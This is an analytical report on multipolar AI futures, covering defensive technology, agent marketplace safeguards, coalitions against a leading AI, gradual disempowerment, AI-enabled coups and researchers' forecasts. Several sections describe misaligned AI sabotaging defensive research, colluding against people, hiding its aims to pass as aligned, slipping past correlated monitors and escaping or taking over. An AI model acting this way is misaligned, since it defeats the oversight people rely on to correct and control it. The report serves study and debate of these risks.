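A person with measles infects about 12 to 18 others in a population with no immunity. Cutting that number 18-fold would bring it to one or below, and the outbreak would stop growing.

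That result assumes everyone has all three protections. If each one instead covers only half of all transmission, independently of the others, ventilation leaves 62.5% of transmission rather than 25%, testing leaves about 67% of that, and the immune boost leaves about 83% of the remainder. Together they cut transmission less than threefold, which would stop many strains of flu but not measles. Most of the benefit therefore comes from the last buildings and people to be protected, which are usually the poorest.

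Buterin thinks a good chance of even partial failure would deter an AI that already had a comfortable position, though he doesn't claim that people would win a biological war against it. Whether the AI would be deterred depends on how much it would lose by failing. With Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's figures, defences that cut an attacker's chance of success to 50% would stop an AI that expected ruinous retaliation, but not one that would lose little if it failed.

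For software, Buterin expects defence to win in the end, as it does in Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, with developers finding the flaws before release. He makes exceptions for flaws that come from misunderstanding what people want, and for unimportant programs that nobody bothers to secure. He also wants chips that buyers can verify. Ishtiaque (2026), in *AI Could Weaken Ethereum Security as Cryptographic Risks Grow, Vitalik Buterin Warns*, reports his more recent warning that AI could weaken the cryptography behind digital money and encrypted messages. This undercuts part of his optimism, because even a program without flaws is little use if an attacker can break the cryptography that protects it.

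Buterin proposes protecting people from superhuman persuasion by giving everyone an AI that runs on their own device and is loyal to them. Each person would then have the help of an analyst only slightly less capable than the persuader. Taiwan's Message Checker, an app that scans for rumours and suspicious links on the user's phone, is an early example. Reaching everyone would take years, but he thinks giving such tools to politicians, civil servants and key programmers would help a great deal.

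Buterin says all of this depends on local authorities running physical security and the leading AI not controlling all of them. The AI must also be unable to hack every country's defences at once, and must not dominate the news so completely that nobody wants to prepare.

Society had done little to prepare by late 2026. According to 80,000 Hours, the start-up incubator EF has a programme called def/acc for founders who want to build defensive technology. Software has had the most attention because of Mythos Preview, which brought a jump in AI hacking ability. Biology is further behind. *Five Things* (2026) reports that in July the biosecurity organisation SecureBio was still urging policymakers to prepare for a "Bio Mythos" moment, meaning a similar jump in biological ability.

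### What the forecasters answered

Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, shares Buterin's worry about building one dominant AI and agrees that blanket hostility to open models is risky. He also concedes that a real conflict would probably be messier than the one in his own scenario.

His main objection is to the idea of a loyal AI on every device. In the race ending, nobody learns how to make an AI loyal to anyone, so the analyst on your phone would be misaligned too. In the same discussion, the AI researcher Abram Demski made the related point that the defensive technology would itself come from AI. Since all the best AIs in the scenario are allied against people, they could simply fail to invent whatever would stop them, or build a poor version of it.

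The researcher Tom Davidson thought people might catch AIs sabotaging defensive work. A company could ask its AI for the fifty most promising defensive projects and ask human experts for their own list. If the experts had a great idea that the AI had missed, that would be some evidence of sabotage, and the company could train against it. Kokotajlo doubted that anyone would conclude the AI was sabotaging the work. He pointed out that OpenAI doesn't pursue the reforms that outside experts would suggest to keep its power in check, and hardly anyone treats this as proof of bad intent. An AI could likewise fund many impressive defences and leave out the few that mattered.

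They also disagreed about how far an aligned AI could fall behind a misaligned one without losing. Kokotajlo feared that six months would be too far. He would be more hopeful if several companies stayed within three months of the leader during an intelligence explosion and at least one had an aligned system, but he expected the extra work of alignment to take more than three months. Davidson replied that factories and other physical infrastructure take years to build, so an AI six months behind wouldn't necessarily lose. His reply is convincing if a takeover needs factories, but much less so if it begins by disabling a rival's computers.

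By late 2026 the leading companies were within two months of each other, so the first of Kokotajlo's conditions held, at least before any intelligence explosion. Nobody yet knows whether the second will hold.

Yudkowsky asked why, if defensive AI reliably stays ahead, nobody had built an AI to talk people out of delusions before chatbots started encouraging them. This is a fair question about what society does by default, though Buterin would presumably answer that he is trying to change that default. Kokotajlo invited Buterin to write his own version of the scenario, showing who builds the defences and when, and predicted that he would find it hard.

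### Rules for a network of agents

Buterin's defences protect people from AI systems that are already powerful. *Distributional AGI Safety*, by Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025), looks at how AI systems deal with one another. It suggests that general ability might first appear in a network of limited agents that pass work to each other, a "patchwork AGI", rather than in a single system.

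One example is a financial report produced by four agents. The first divides up the request, the second searches for news and company filings, the third extracts the figures, and the fourth writes code to find trends. The first agent then combines the results into a report that none of the four could have produced alone.

The idea goes back to the researcher Eric Drexler, who argued in 2019 that superintelligent abilities were more likely to come from many AI services, each with a bounded task, than from one all-purpose agent. Tomašev and colleagues add that the best models cost too much for most jobs, so businesses will keep buying cheaper specialist models and software that sends each task to the right one.

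An AGI made up of many agents might arrive without anyone noticing. Developers can test a single model before they release it, but a network of agents is never released as a whole, so there is no obvious point at which to test it. Its abilities could grow slowly, or jump when someone introduces a better program for dividing up the work. It might also hire people for the jobs it couldn't do. Tomašev and colleagues therefore want overseers to watch for groups of agents that routinely solve problems none of their members can solve alone.

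They propose four layers of safeguards, centred on a marketplace where agents trade services under fixed rules.

| Layer | Purpose | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Market design | Make harmful behaviour difficult or unprofitable | Guarded connections to the outside world, an identity that links each agent to its legal owner, automatic halts when activity surges |
| Baseline agent safety | Keep unreliable agents out | Certified resistance to manipulation, a dependable way to switch an agent off |
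| Monitoring and oversight | Catch what the rules did not prevent | Trained human overseers, searches for unusually capable clusters of agents |
| Regulation | Apply outside authority | Legal liability, compulsory insurance, taxes on dangerous concentrations of computing power |

One of the market rules is a deposit that an agent loses if it misbehaves. Suppose cheating on a task would gain an agent G, and overseers catch a cheat with probability c. If a caught cheat gains nothing and loses its deposit, cheating doesn't pay as long as

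c × deposit > (1 − c) × G

If an agent can gain $1,000 by cheating and has a 10% chance of getting caught, its deposit has to exceed $9,000 to deter it. If overseers catch half of all cheats, $1,000 is enough. Deposits are a sensible way to discourage fraud, but no deposit is large enough to deter a group of agents that expects to take over the whole market.

Tomašev and colleagues propose four layers of safeguards because they expect each one to fail sometimes. If each layer missed one dangerous event in ten, and the misses were unrelated, all four would miss only one in 10,000. But the misses could be related. For example, one AI might judge whether an agent had done its job while another monitored the market. If both used the same underlying model as the agents, one trick could get past every layer, and all four might miss closer to one event in ten.

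They acknowledge other weaknesses. The marketplace is useful only if agents can affect the real world, but every connection that lets them do so is also a possible way to escape. People who have to approve important actions could face far more requests than they can check. Safe agents may cost more to run than careless ones and lose business to them. Someone has to run the marketplace, so a government, a company or the agents themselves might capture it. They also write that many of the measures still need to be developed.

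The connections between agents, by contrast, already exist. In November 2024, Anthropic introduced a standard way to link models to data and tools, and Google followed with one for agents to communicate with each other. OpenAI's agents got onto the internet in 2026 and acted together, even though they were inside one company that had strong reasons to contain them. Containing agents would be harder in a marketplace with thousands of owners.

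A year of progress has also weakened the patchwork hypothesis a little. In December 2025, Tomašev and colleagues wrote that most models failed at software tasks longer than about three hours. Single agents now often manage a day's work, so general ability may arrive in one system before it arrives in a network. The rules would still matter, because several AGIs would also have to deal with one another. *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms* (Bariach and Law, 2026) likewise argues that making models well behaved one at a time isn't enough once agents collaborate.

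### Coalitions against a leader

Rules only work if someone is strong enough to enforce them, and an AI system that became more powerful than all the others could ignore them. Millidge argues that the other systems would unite against it before it became that powerful.

Millidge compares the situation to strategy games such as *Civilization*, where a larger empire can support more cities, science and soldiers, and so win more land. A player who gets ahead usually beats the computer, but usually doesn't beat other people, because they can see what is coming and form an alliance. He thinks European states played much the same game in the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries.

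Suppose one AI system has 30% of all resources and four others have 17.5% each. The leader is much stronger than any rival, but any two of them together have 35%. If all four unite, the leader wins only if

30 > e × 70

where e is how effectively the allies work together, from 0 to 1. They can afford to be clumsy, since anything above about 43% is enough.

A coalition against a leading AI has to act quickly. If the leader's resources double every month and its four rivals' double every two months, the leader matches all four combined after about two and a half months. Millidge accepts that very fast growth would defeat a coalition. He also thinks AI systems would suffer less than human empires from internal quarrels and poor communication, which have usually limited how large empires get. So a leading AI could keep compounding its gains for longer than any state has.

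The coalition would also need to know who was ahead, and companies keep their best models private. No coalition of AI systems has had to restrain a leader, so the evidence comes from games and states. In both, alliances have defeated leaders, but the games also tend to end with two large blocs permanently at war. A war like that between AI blocs would be bad for any people caught between them.

### Learning from failed attempts

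Millidge argues that having many systems also gives people more than one attempt at alignment. He doubts that the alignment researchers of 2015 could have aligned GPT-4 without first seeing it or its predecessors. Developers aligned it reasonably well because they had years of trial and error with weaker models. If no system can take over, a badly aligned first AGI is a setback, and better-aligned ones soon replace it.

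To see how much this helps, suppose each new generation of AI has a chance q of being aligned, and each failure has a chance d of causing an irreversible catastrophe. After any other failure, people try again. The chance that they eventually succeed is

q / (q + (1 − q)d)

If d is 1, as with a single all-powerful system, every failure is fatal and the formula reduces to q. The table uses 30% for q.

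| Chance that a failure is fatal | Chance of eventual success |
|---|---|
| 100% | 30% |
| 50% | 46% |
| 5% | 90% |

So defences and repeated attempts support each other. Defences lower d, and people then have time to learn, which should raise q.

The calculation assumes that people recognise a failure and that the failed system lets them replace it. A system that hides its aims could pass for a success and help to train the next generation. Millidge himself worries that success might not last, because competition could gradually make aligned systems less aligned or favour systems that spend nothing on people.

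Millidge also expects less pressure to race. If the first AGI can take everything, a project that falls three months behind has lost, and every week spent on safety risks losing the race. If it can't, a project that falls behind loses only some sales, so it can take time to be careful. The companies of late 2026 are racing all the same. He could still be right about the stakes, because companies race when they believe the winner will take everything, whether or not it's true. But the pressure will ease only if the leading companies come to believe him.

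### Defences that also restrain an aligned system

Millidge points out that defences against takeover by a misaligned AI also stop an aligned AI from disabling its misaligned rivals. These defences make a future with many systems more likely, which is good only if that future is the safer one.

Let a be the chance that the first superintelligence would be aligned if it could take control, and m the chance that people would fare well among many systems that can't overpower each other. On this measure, the defences are worth having if m is greater than a. Someone who puts a at 10%, as Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein do in their example, should welcome the defences even if a world of many systems is dangerous, as long as m is above 10%. A company that thinks its own superintelligence has an 80% chance of being aligned will see the defences as an obstacle.

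Much of the current argument over strategy is about what Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, calls "plan C", an option he wants to keep open. *Contra Scott on SURA* (Buterin, 2026) summarizes it as a plan in which safety-minded companies first race to extend their lead. Just before AI becomes truly dangerous, they pause together, use the lead to make one system safe, and release it at the last moment before the other companies catch up.

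Buterin answers that any company could adopt the same plan, since they all believe they are the good side. He prefers methods that would still make the world better if everyone used them, a principle he credits to Alexander's own earlier essays. He has only "medium confidence" in all this. In 2025 he still saw slowing AI down as part of the answer. According to *Vitalik Buterin warnt* (Dobler, 2026), he has since come to think it is hopeless, and he warns that without an alternative, AI safety will end in the dominance of a few.

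Millidge argues that if a single dominant system would probably be bad, as Buterin believes, then even a project that can't win should race, because a close follower leaves the leader less time to take control. This conflicts with the hope that a world of many systems would make the race less intense. Buterin doesn't go that far, and says that speeding up frontier AI isn't good just because the result is open.

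The conflict is less severe for some defences than for others. Clean air and well-written software would not stop an aligned system from showing that a rival was misaligned, and the rival's government could then order the rival's data centre to close. These defences would hinder the aligned system only if that government refused and the system had to break in.

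## Losing human control although most AI systems obey

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose control of their future even if the defences work and nearly every AI system does what its owner asks. No AI has to plot against anyone, seize power or even want it. Companies, governments and individuals could hand over one task after another to AI, usually for good reasons, until the institutions that run society no longer need people.

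### Why institutions serve people now

People influence economies, cultures and states through deliberate acts such as voting, striking and boycotting, and also because these institutions depend on them. A factory that treats its workers too badly loses them, and a government that ruins its taxpayers runs short of money. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that this dependence helps people more than voting does. The dependence is easy to overlook because no society has ever run without human labour.

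In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of economic output, and workers have received about 60% of output as pay for over a century. So the economy mostly consists of people making things for other people. You can buy a cup of coffee because farmers, lorry drivers and baristas earn money by supplying it, and you earned money by doing something else. If AI did all this work, people would lose their wages, and companies would have less reason to make what people want.

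Earlier machines took over narrow tasks such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved to work that machines couldn't do. AI might do the new work too. In a simple model based on work by the economists Korinek and Suh, wages rise while there are still some tasks that only people can do, then collapse before automation is complete. If that is right, rising wages in the early years would be weak evidence of what comes later.

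### Why competition pushes people out

A company that has a person approve every decision is slower than one that lets AI decide. It also has to pay payroll taxes and follow employment law for that person, and neither applies to AI. As more jobs look likely to disappear, employers and students have less reason to invest in training for those jobs, which makes AI even more attractive.

Companies that keep people in charge can shrink as a share of the economy even if none of them changes its policy. Suppose they make up 90% of the economy and grow by 3% a year, while fully automated companies grow by 10%. The human-run companies' share falls to 71% after 20 years and 25% after 50. If the automated companies grow by 30% a year, it falls to 8% in 20 years. A law could make every company in a country keep people in charge, but that country might then fall behind others.

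In the milder outcome, which Kulveit and colleagues call "relative disempowerment", people remain well off but lose influence. If the economy grew tenfold while people's share of income fell from 100% to 20%, their income would double, but they would direct only a fifth of the economy.

In "absolute disempowerment", people can no longer afford what they need because they have to bid against AI-run businesses for land, energy and raw materials. If people's incomes doubled but land and energy became five times as expensive, they could buy only 40% as much of either as before. Entertainment might still be almost free.

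### How the state and culture change

Governments have needed people to pay taxes, staff offices and fight wars, and this gave them a reason to provide schools and extend the vote. A government funded by oil money has less need to listen to its citizens, and the same might be true of a government funded by taxes from AI companies.

Even a dictator needs soldiers and police, who may refuse to fire on a crowd, whereas obedient machines would not. AI surveillance could also detect a protest before it began.

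Oil money does not always weaken democracy. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and still is one. But most Norwegian adults still work and pay tax, and could go on strike, so Norway doesn't show what happens when a state no longer needs its people at all.

Culture has also depended on people, so an ideology that destroyed the communities that believed in it tended to disappear with them. AI systems that write, recommend and read content could keep such an ideology alive without human followers. They could also develop more persuasive propaganda or more addictive AI companions faster than people learned to resist them.

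Kulveit and colleagues give a small example of culture spreading through machines. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot showed a moody and sometimes hostile personality called Sydney, which did little harm. Nobody chose to pass Sydney on, but posts and news stories about it became part of the training data for later models, and a few lines of prompting can now bring out similar behaviour in models from other companies.

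These institutions may not keep one another in check. If the state taxed AI companies and gave everyone an income, people would depend on the government for money when the government no longer depended on them for taxes. AI companies could also use their profits to influence voters and politicians, as tobacco companies did for decades. Kulveit and colleagues say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to stop the process, and that aligning each AI system with its designers' intentions would not be enough.

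### Two earlier accounts

Paul Christiano described a similar decline in *What failure looks like* (2019), but assumed that people had failed to align AI properly. The systems he describes pursue what people can measure instead of what people want. An AI can learn by trial and error the best way to persuade Bob to vote for Alice, but not whether Bob should vote for her. An AI-run police force might reduce reported crimes by discouraging people from reporting them.

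In the scenario Christiano calls "going out with a whimper", people would notice such failures for a while and choose better measures. As the systems became more complicated, people would need AI to choose the measures too, and that AI would have the same fault. People might never all agree that things had gone wrong, because they would be getting richer and experts would disagree about whether the changes were bad.

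The same essay describes how a slow loss of control could end in a sudden one, which it calls "going out with a bang". Some systems might seek influence and behave well only while people could still recover from a widespread failure. After that point, a war or natural disaster might set off many failures at once.

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), Andrew Critch tells a story about competing companies. Software that helps managers ends up replacing them, and companies that don't use it fall behind. The automated companies trade with each other faster than regulators can follow. They sell people excellent goods very cheaply, so it is hard to prove in court that they do harm. By the time everyone agrees that the companies are a threat, people depend on their factories and can't shut them down. The companies then use up farmland, drinking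 water and oxygen until people can no longer survive.

Critch retells the story with engineers losing their jobs before managers, and again with banks that automate instead of falling behind, and both versions end the same way as the first. He compares this to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and that person catches up. Making one company's AI safer might likewise change little, because other companies would take that company's place. Critch therefore wants to reduce competitive pressure as well as align individual systems.

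However, a company with an aligned AI could automate as fully as its rivals and still serve its shareholders, who also need oxygen. So competition alone doesn't explain why all the companies would turn against people. Competition might explain it if aligned AI cost more to run, or if shareholders couldn't tell what their companies were doing. Each company's owners might also profit from damage that everyone suffers, as happens with pollution. This could happen even if every AI obeyed its owner, but governments have sometimes solved such problems by law.

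Critch also gives a shorter example in which no AI is disobedient. Two countries each build a system that detects attacks and automatically retaliates with everything it has. Each government wants its system to work this way because the threat should deter the other side. Then one system malfunctions and starts a war that kills everyone.

### Obedient AI in the hands of a few

Even if shareholders kept control of their companies' AI, most people would have little say because they own few shares. *The value of moral diversity*, by Forethought, which researches the transition to advanced AI, points out that capital is distributed far more unequally than labour, so automation could concentrate wealth among the owners of capital. Power is still fairly dispersed today. According to 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*, no country earns more than a quarter of the world's income, and no company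 earns even 1%.

A small group could also seize power deliberately. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, describe three dangers:

- A head of state or another leader could replace officials and soldiers with AI systems loyal only to that leader.
- Someone could build secret loyalties into AI systems that other people use.
- A few people could keep the AI abilities most useful for a coup to themselves.

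They propose setting rules for the legitimate use of AI, enforcing those rules with technical measures, and giving several groups the means to prevent a coup.

Power could also shift without a coup. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Rose Hadshar discusses a future in which American voters keep electing whoever offers them the most material benefits. In that future, a few oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment and shape what people believe, and voters go along with this because they are getting richer.

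*Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026), an article from Forethought's newsletter, gives a roughly 23% chance that a group of fewer than 25 people will gain control of the future. The estimate assumes that superintelligence arrives this century and that AI systems reliably obey whoever controls them.

Most of the risk involves a head of government. The two most likely routes are an autocracy overtaking the democracies in AI and the head of a democratic government joining forces with a leading AI company. Takeovers by company leaders add up to only about 8%, mainly because a company's government can see it becoming too powerful and has the means to stop it.

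The 23% comes partly from gut feeling and partly from a simple model whose inputs are also gut estimates, and the ranges are wide. It also depends on two assumptions. If the chance that both are true is 50%, this part of the risk is about 11.5%, and futures in which alignment only partly works add some more.

The leading AI companies are nearly tied, which makes it harder for any one group to take over. But in *Could a company overpower nations?*, Cotra (2026) expects every country's armed forces to come to depend on AI for protection from other countries' AI. She thinks this would be extremely precarious even without misalignment, particularly during an intelligence explosion.

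### Whether alignment makes misuse easier

An AGI is of little use to a would-be dictator unless it follows orders, so aligning AGI could make it easier to misuse. *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) calls this the "AGI alignment dilemma". Misaligned AGI might disempower everyone, while aligned AGI might let some people subjugate the rest.

They argue that many current alignment techniques plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse. A method that makes an AI follow its operator's instructions more reliably does so whether the operator is a hospital or a secret police force.

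To see when alignment is still worth having, let a be the chance that AGI is aligned, t the chance that a misaligned AGI takes over, and m the chance that people use an aligned one to cause a catastrophe. Then

P(catastrophe) = (1 − a) × t + a × m

Suppose t is 60% and m is 23%, as above. Raising a from 50% to 90% lowers the total risk from about 42% to 27%. But if the method that achieves this also doubles m to 46%, the total rises to about 47%. So aligning AGI can make sense even though it makes misuse possible, but some ways of doing it could leave us worse off.

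Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think the dilemma could be escaped, because in principle an alignment method need not make misuse easier. For example, an AI might carry out ordinary requests but refuse to help with a coup. However, its developers would have to decide what counts as a coup, and an AI that can refuse its owners may also be harder to correct. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung particularly emphasize good governance, which could limit what people do with an obedient system.

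### What could keep people in control

If most AI systems are aligned, people will have very capable advisers. In *AI and democracy*, Page (2026) suggests that citizens could use AI agents to check politicians' claims against the evidence and their past statements, a task that takes time and expertise today. A good adviser could also warn voters that a popular law would make them dependent on the state.

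A warning doesn't help much when the problem is competition. An AI could tell a chief executive that everyone will lose if all companies automate, but the executive's company would still do best by automating. People would need a binding agreement, and AI advisers might help with that too, by negotiating for thousands of companies at once and checking that each complied. In *AI 2027*, the superintelligences make a deal like this for themselves.

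Share ownership is another possible safeguard. If everyone held shares in AI companies, they would still have an income after wages disappeared, and they could vote on what the companies did. That would give them more control than payments that the government could withdraw. But shares are worth something only if courts and police enforce the owners' rights. If AI runs the courts and the police, that enforcement depends largely on whom the AI obeys.

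The most hopeful reply is that slow change leaves time to correct mistakes. Societies have gradually learned to deal with spam and become more aware of online radicalisation. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) also criticises gradual scenarios for assuming that technology will keep advancing without interruption. Mass unemployment might lead voters to restrict AI while governments still need their support.

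People are already discussing the danger. In October, CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of may be the hardest* (2026) quoted a researcher who called it "a civilization-scale problem". But to stop the process in time, people need to know how far it has gone. Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring AI's share of economic output, the fraction of major company decisions that AI mostly makes, and how much popular culture still comes from people. A government could then set limits before it became clear who would lose by them.

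### How these futures compare with a sudden takeover

These futures differ from a sudden takeover in how much people would suffer and how long they would have to change course.

| Outcome | What happens to people | When they could still correct it |
|---|---|---|
| Sudden takeover by a misaligned superintelligence | They die, or live only if the AI allows it | Only before the takeover |
| Relative disempowerment | They may be rich but have little influence | For years, while institutions still need them |
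| Absolute disempowerment | They struggle to get necessities and may die out | Hardly at all, since they have nothing to bargain with |
| Rule by a small group | It depends on the rulers | Mostly before AI replaces the people who could refuse orders |

Relative disempowerment is much less bad than extinction. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) describes a conversation with an employee of a big AI company who saw no alternative to permanent rule by AI, which he hoped would be benevolent. He didn't prefer this outcome but thought it "much better" than his greatest fear, that everyone might die.

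However, relative disempowerment may not last, because people with wealth but no influence can't stop others from taking their wealth. Kulveit and colleagues think the process could plausibly end in human extinction, because people need a lot of resources to flourish and would have no way to keep them.

Rule by a small group is harder to compare with an AI takeover. In a post about their report, Davidson and colleagues say one person taking over the world might be even worse than an AI doing so. A human ruler would probably want other people to exist, which a misaligned AI might not. But a human ruler can be vengeful or enjoy cruelty, while an AI that was indifferent to people would have no reason to make them suffer as an end in itself.

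Dictatorships have usually ended because the ruler died, the army changed sides or the economy collapsed. Obedient AI could stop the army from changing sides and keep the economy running, and medical advances might keep the ruler alive. A dictatorship could then be as permanent as an AI takeover.

A gradual loss of control is easiest to reverse near the beginning. A country that automates its tax offices can go back to human staff while some former employees still remember how to do the work. After a generation, it would have to train new staff from scratch, and perhaps only the AI it wanted to replace could teach them.

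## How likely researchers think each future is

Nearly all published forecasts are about how soon very capable AI will arrive or how likely a disaster is, not how many systems there would be. They therefore don't support the common claim that AI safety researchers think a single misaligned superintelligence is more likely than a world of many mostly aligned AGIs. The researchers who have written about the number of systems disagree, and some who expect many are still very worried.

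### What the forecasts ask

In a November 2026 interview with Patel, Paul Christiano gave about a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers don't slow down. Patel's summary describes this as AI "powerful enough to overthrow the government". Christiano also put the risk of an AI takeover within the year nearer to 10% than to 1%. Dividing the second figure by the first wouldn't show how often superintelligence would lead to a takeover, because only the first estimate is conditional on developers not slowing down. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, paraphrases him as giving a 50% chance of a disastrous end, with no date specified, if developers go as fast as they can.

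Later that month Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil discussed the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AI better than any human expert. Patel reports that Kokotajlo puts the chance above 50% and Erdil puts it around 20%. They mainly disagree about whether better AI could keep speeding up research if the supply of chips were fixed. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, while Kokotajlo thinks AI is slightly more likely than not to take over all AI research in 2027.

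Other forecasts estimate the chance that AI kills everyone. Outlook India's *AI Could 'Kill All Humans'?* quotes Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic but considers the risk from existing models low: "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade". Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports this alongside estimates of 10% to 20% from the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and up to 20% from Elon Musk. Dario Amodei's 25% is for things going "really, really badly", which need not mean extinction. Researchers call all such figures "p(doom)", but Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) notes that people define doom differently and that there is no scientific way to calculate the odds.

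| Who, and when | Event | Condition | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano, November 2026 | Superintelligence within a year | Developers don't slow down | About 1 in 3 |
| Christiano, November 2026 | AI takeover within a year | None | Nearer 10% than 1% |
| Kokotajlo, November 2026 | Intelligence explosion before 2029 | None | Above 50% |
| Erdil, November 2026 | Intelligence explosion before 2029 | None | About 20% |
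| Hubinger, September 2026 | AI kills everyone within a decade | None | Above 10% |
| Amodei, 2025 | Things go "really, really badly" | None | 25% |

Forecasts that look far apart can describe much the same future. In 2026 the safety researcher Buck Shlegeris gave a 35% chance of an AI takeover within ten years. He mostly agrees with Ryan Greenblatt, who thinks a takeover would have about a 25% chance of leading to human extinction. Multiplying the two gives about a 9% chance of extinction, which is close to Hubinger's figure, although Greenblatt allows up to 300 years for extinction to happen.

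None of these forecasts covers whether one AI system or many would be in control. Kokotajlo and Christiano both write about AI systems in the plural, but the plural could also refer to copies of a single model.

The date of a forecast also matters, and Christiano's earlier optimism no longer reflects what he thinks. In a 2021 AXRP interview, he guessed that the possibility of failing to align AI made the future 10% to 20% worse on average. That could mean a 10% to 20% chance of losing all of the future's value, or a larger chance of losing part of it. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) reports that by September 2026 he saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term", although he had long expected AI to develop fairly gradually.

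### What the surveys ask

The largest survey of researchers, from 2023, covered 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences and journals. Rendall and colleagues report that respondents gave a 50% chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all tasks by 2047. More than half thought there was at least an even chance that technology would then advance over ten times as fast within five years. Such a speed-up would help a leading project pull further ahead, but it could also help several projects advance together.

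Most of those 2,778 people were not safety specialists. A smaller survey covered people closer to the group the popular claim is about. In February 2026, before an invitation-only summit for leaders in existential risk, 59 attendees gave answers for publication. Their median estimate of the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, with answers ranging from 5% to 95%. Their median date for a 50% chance of AGI was 2033.

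The question about extinction or disempowerment covered every cause, so a respondent could have had in mind one rogue superintelligence, many systems that shared a flaw, a dictator with obedient AI, or an engineered virus. Of the 59 respondents, 43 wanted more effort spent on takeovers by people using AI. On average, the group leaned slightly towards spending less on takeovers by misaligned AI. But people may want to spend more on a danger because others neglect it, even if they don't think it more likely.

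The 59 respondents aren't typical of everyone who works on AI safety, either. One critic of the survey guessed that the summit's guests represented about 30% of thinking in the field, and some of them had read memos beforehand arguing for more work on takeovers by people. Neither survey asked how many superintelligences there would be.

### What an intelligence explosion would imply about the number

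We can use the forecasts from Kokotajlo and Erdil to see what someone would have to believe in order to expect a single system. The chance of one system ending up in control is

P(one) = P(explosion) × P(one | explosion) + P(no explosion) × P(one | no explosion)

where "explosion" means an intelligence explosion before 2029. If its chance is exactly 50%, one system is more likely than not only if the two conditional chances add up to more than 100%. For example, if they are 80% and 10%, the total is 45%. With Erdil's 20%, even an explosion that always left one system in control wouldn't be enough by itself. The chance of a single system without an early explosion would also have to be above 37.5%.

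A single winner could emerge even without an intelligence explosion by 2029, because the explosion might come later or a leader might pull away through ordinary growth. But someone who thinks an explosion is likely need not expect a single winner. In Kokotajlo's scenario, two superintelligences end up bargaining with each other even though an explosion occurs.

Even if the chance of one system is 45%, the chance of one misaligned system would be only 22.5% if such a system were as likely to be aligned as not.

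### Who expects one system, and who expects many

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein are unusual in asking directly how many superintelligences to expect. In their draft, *The Polarity Problem*, they tentatively lean towards one.

Yudkowsky and Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, are less clear about which future they think is more likely. Yudkowsky's 2008 forecast and the story of Sable both favour a single system, but their argument about training applies to any number of systems. So their confidence that everyone would die doesn't show that they are confident only one AI would be left.

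In his review of their book, Scott Alexander writes that most other people worried about AI expect several systems. He is well informed, but this is his impression rather than a count. Still, it directly contradicts the popular claim.

In an early forum essay, "Utopia in the Fog", Zeke Sherman argued that a single superintelligence was plausible but perhaps not the most likely outcome. He reasoned that if one system can't improve quickly enough to leave all the others behind, three or four probably can't either, so the ability would become widespread. That conclusion is hasty, because the leading AI companies of late 2026 are almost level with one another but far ahead of most organisations. Building the best models takes enormous amounts of money and computing power.

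An early commenter on the essay also expected many superintelligent systems rather than one. But the commenter denied that this made alignment less important, since people would still want each system to do what they intended. With many systems, an aligned AI also has to compete with unaligned ones, so it has to be made safe without losing much of its ability.

Sherman replied that if no AI quickly gains a decisive advantage, developers don't have to get the design right the first time, because they can build many systems and weed out the bad ones. Millidge later made much the same point about repeated attempts. Sherman and the commenter agreed about the likely number of systems but disagreed about how much alignment research would help.

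| Who | Number expected | Main reason | What it would mean for people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky, 2008 | One | An AI that improves itself soon leaves rivals behind | Disaster unless its goals are right |
| Bostrom, 2005 | One decision-making body, eventually | Several routes, including governments | Could be good, bad or neutral |
| Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein | Probably one | Attacks finish before defences are ready | Many systems would be safer |
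| Millidge | Many | Coalitions restrain a leader | More chances to get alignment right |
| Sherman | Many, tentatively | Getting better at solving problems becomes harder | Competition could erode what people value |
| The commenter | Many | AI arrives before the world is closely coordinated | Misalignment is still a serious danger |

The table covers only seven people, chosen because they wrote about the subject, so it can't show what most researchers think. It does show that expecting many systems and being hopeful are separate beliefs. Another forum commenter doubted that any single system could get far ahead of everyone else, but thought people would probably lose control eventually through the chaotic interaction of many AIs.

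The popular claim may come from the attention single-system futures get. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* argues that people have explored too little how likely and how desirable many-system futures are. A lone AI that turns on its makers is also much easier to describe than dozens of systems trading, competing and forming alliances.

### Which reasons people rely on

In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) looked at the reasons people give for their views on AI risk. They took transcripts of the Lex Fridman podcast from April 2018 to March 2026 and used several language models to break each guest's argument into its premises, including unstated ones. Two people checked the results for a sample of thirty speakers.

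The podcast yielded 106 pessimistic conclusions about existential risk and 87 optimistic ones. Koçak and colleagues paired each pessimistic argument with each optimistic one and identified the basic points on which they conflicted. About 40% of these points were about cause and effect, 26% were predictions, 19% were about present facts, and 11% were about what would be desirable. So the two sides largely agree about the present situation and that extinction would be terrible, but they expect different outcomes.

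Twelve of the pessimists argued that a misaligned superintelligence would pursue goals that had no place for people. Another common reason for pessimism was that AI would develop faster than people could oversee it. Ten of the optimists saw no credible path to superintelligence in the near term, a view that is much harder to defend now than when many of these episodes came out. Other optimists thought AI would lack dangerous drives because people design it, whereas animals evolved.

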